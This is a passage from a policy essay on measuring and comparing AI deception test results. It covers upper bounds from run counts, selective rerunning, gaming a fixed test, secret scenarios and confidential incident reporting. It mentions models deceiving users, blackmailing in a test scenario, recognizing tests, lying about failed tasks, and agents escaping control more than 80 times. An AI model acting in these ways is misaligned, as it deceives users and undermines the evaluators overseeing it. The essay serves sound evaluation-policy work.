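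- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board is to aim to review its compliance.

An auditor could check whether a company's tests were thorough and whether its system card matched the results. But the milestones do not include a common test or a duty to publish results, and each company hires its own auditor. A company with strict standards could still publish worse numbers than one with lax standards.

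### Twelve in 1,000 and none in 50

Suppose Developer A runs a deception test 1,000 times and its model deceives the user in 12 runs, or 1.2%. Developer B runs the same test 50 times and sees no deception, so B would look better in a headline.

B's result is weak evidence, however. If a model deceives people at a true rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. If B's model deceived people at a rate of 1.2%, the same as A's, B would still have a 0.988⁵⁰, or about 55%, chance of seeing no deception.

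To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with B's result, set the chance of 50 clean runs equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The 95% upper bound is therefore 5.8% for B and, by the same method, about 1.9% for A. A's result is much stronger evidence against a high failure rate, even though it includes 12 failures and B's includes none.

| Runs without any deception | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1.2% |
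|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Less than 0.001% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the upper bound after a clean result. B would need 249 clean runs to claim, with the same confidence, that its model's rate was below the 1.2% that A observed.

### What a common rule would repair

Requiring a minimum number of runs would remove B's unearned advantage. If the minimum were 1,000 and B's true rate were 3%, B would find about 30 cases to A's 12, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Any customers A lost would go to a rival with a better model, so A would deserve the loss.

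If a minimum number of runs is impractical because each run takes an agent hours, developers could at least publish how many they did. Readers can work out an upper bound on the rate of deception from "none in 50", but not from "we observed no deception". Without the number of tests, they also can't tell whether California's figure for OpenAI, more than 80 losses of control, is a high or a low rate. A rival with weaker monitoring might have recorded fewer.

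The reported number must include every run. Suppose B's true rate is 1.2% and it repeats the 50-run test until it gets a clean batch. Its chance of getting one is 55% on the first attempt, 79% within two and 91% within three. To prevent this, B could register the test with an auditor before starting and then report the result either way.

The number of runs also doesn't measure how well a developer recognizes deception. Suppose A's staff read every transcript and catch every case, while B uses a program that catches half of them. If B's model deceives people in 3% of runs, B would record about 15 cases in 1,000 runs. That is close to A's 12, although B's model deceives people two and a half times as often. A common test therefore needs a common way of marking the answers and common conditions, such as the instructions the model receives and the tools it can use.

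Even a perfect comparison would not show how often a model deceives users in ordinary use. A model might deceive 1.2% of users in a scenario designed to tempt it and almost nobody elsewhere, or behave well in the test and badly in a situation the designers never imagined. Testing also cannot practically rule out rare tendencies. Showing that a model misbehaves less than once in a million conversations would take about three million runs with no misbehavior, yet a tendency that rare would still appear about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

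### Gaming a fixed test

A developer could train its model on the published test scenario until the model showed no deception in 1,000 runs, then truthfully report an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of deception in that scenario. The model might still deceive people in slightly different situations. Even without this training, a model might behave well because it recognizes the test.

The usual defense is to keep some of the scenarios secret and replace them regularly. If a model deceives users in 0.2% of runs on the published scenarios and 4% on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the secret scenarios must pass through them, and the developer may be able to read them. Outsiders cannot check whether a secret test is any good, and frequent replacement makes this year's results hard to compare with last year's.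 Keeping a few secret scenarios unchanged would allow some comparison, but they could leak.

The holder of the secret scenarios would need much the same qualities as NASA. It must be competent and independent, and developers must trust it not to favor a rival. An external auditor might be suitable if one auditor or a shared panel tested every developer, but if each company hired its own, the auditors might compete to be lenient.

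A common test could also discourage the exploratory work that finds new problems. Anthropic invented the blackmail scenario itself, and no standard required it to. If customers and officials look only at the common score, a developer gains little from inventing harder tests and risks bad publicity when its model fails them. Findings from exploratory work are therefore the best candidates for a confidential channel. New scenarios could reach other developers that way and eventually be added to the common test.

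### What confidentiality could hide

Under this arrangement, a company might send an alarming result to a confidential exchange, tell its critics that it had reported the matter responsibly, and keep selling the model. Customers would not learn that they should keep the model away from private emails.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a company can keep from the public even when it cooperates. The AI research centers METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. They published valuable findings about the agents but very little about the company. The public did not learn that OpenAI had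 lost control of its agents more than 80 times until California sued.

Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons be public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct mistakes and point out concrete risks, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. ASRS already works roughly this way.

With AI models, though, a report is sometimes useful only if it names the model. Pilots can avoid a confusing chart without knowing who misread it, because they all use the same chart. A business that learns only that "a leading model" lies about failed tasks cannot tell whether it is already using that model. The exchange could give the developer a fixed period to fix the fault, then publish the name if the fault remained. But a developer that expected to miss the deadline would have a reason not to report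 the fault, unless the law required reporting or an auditor was likely to find the fault.
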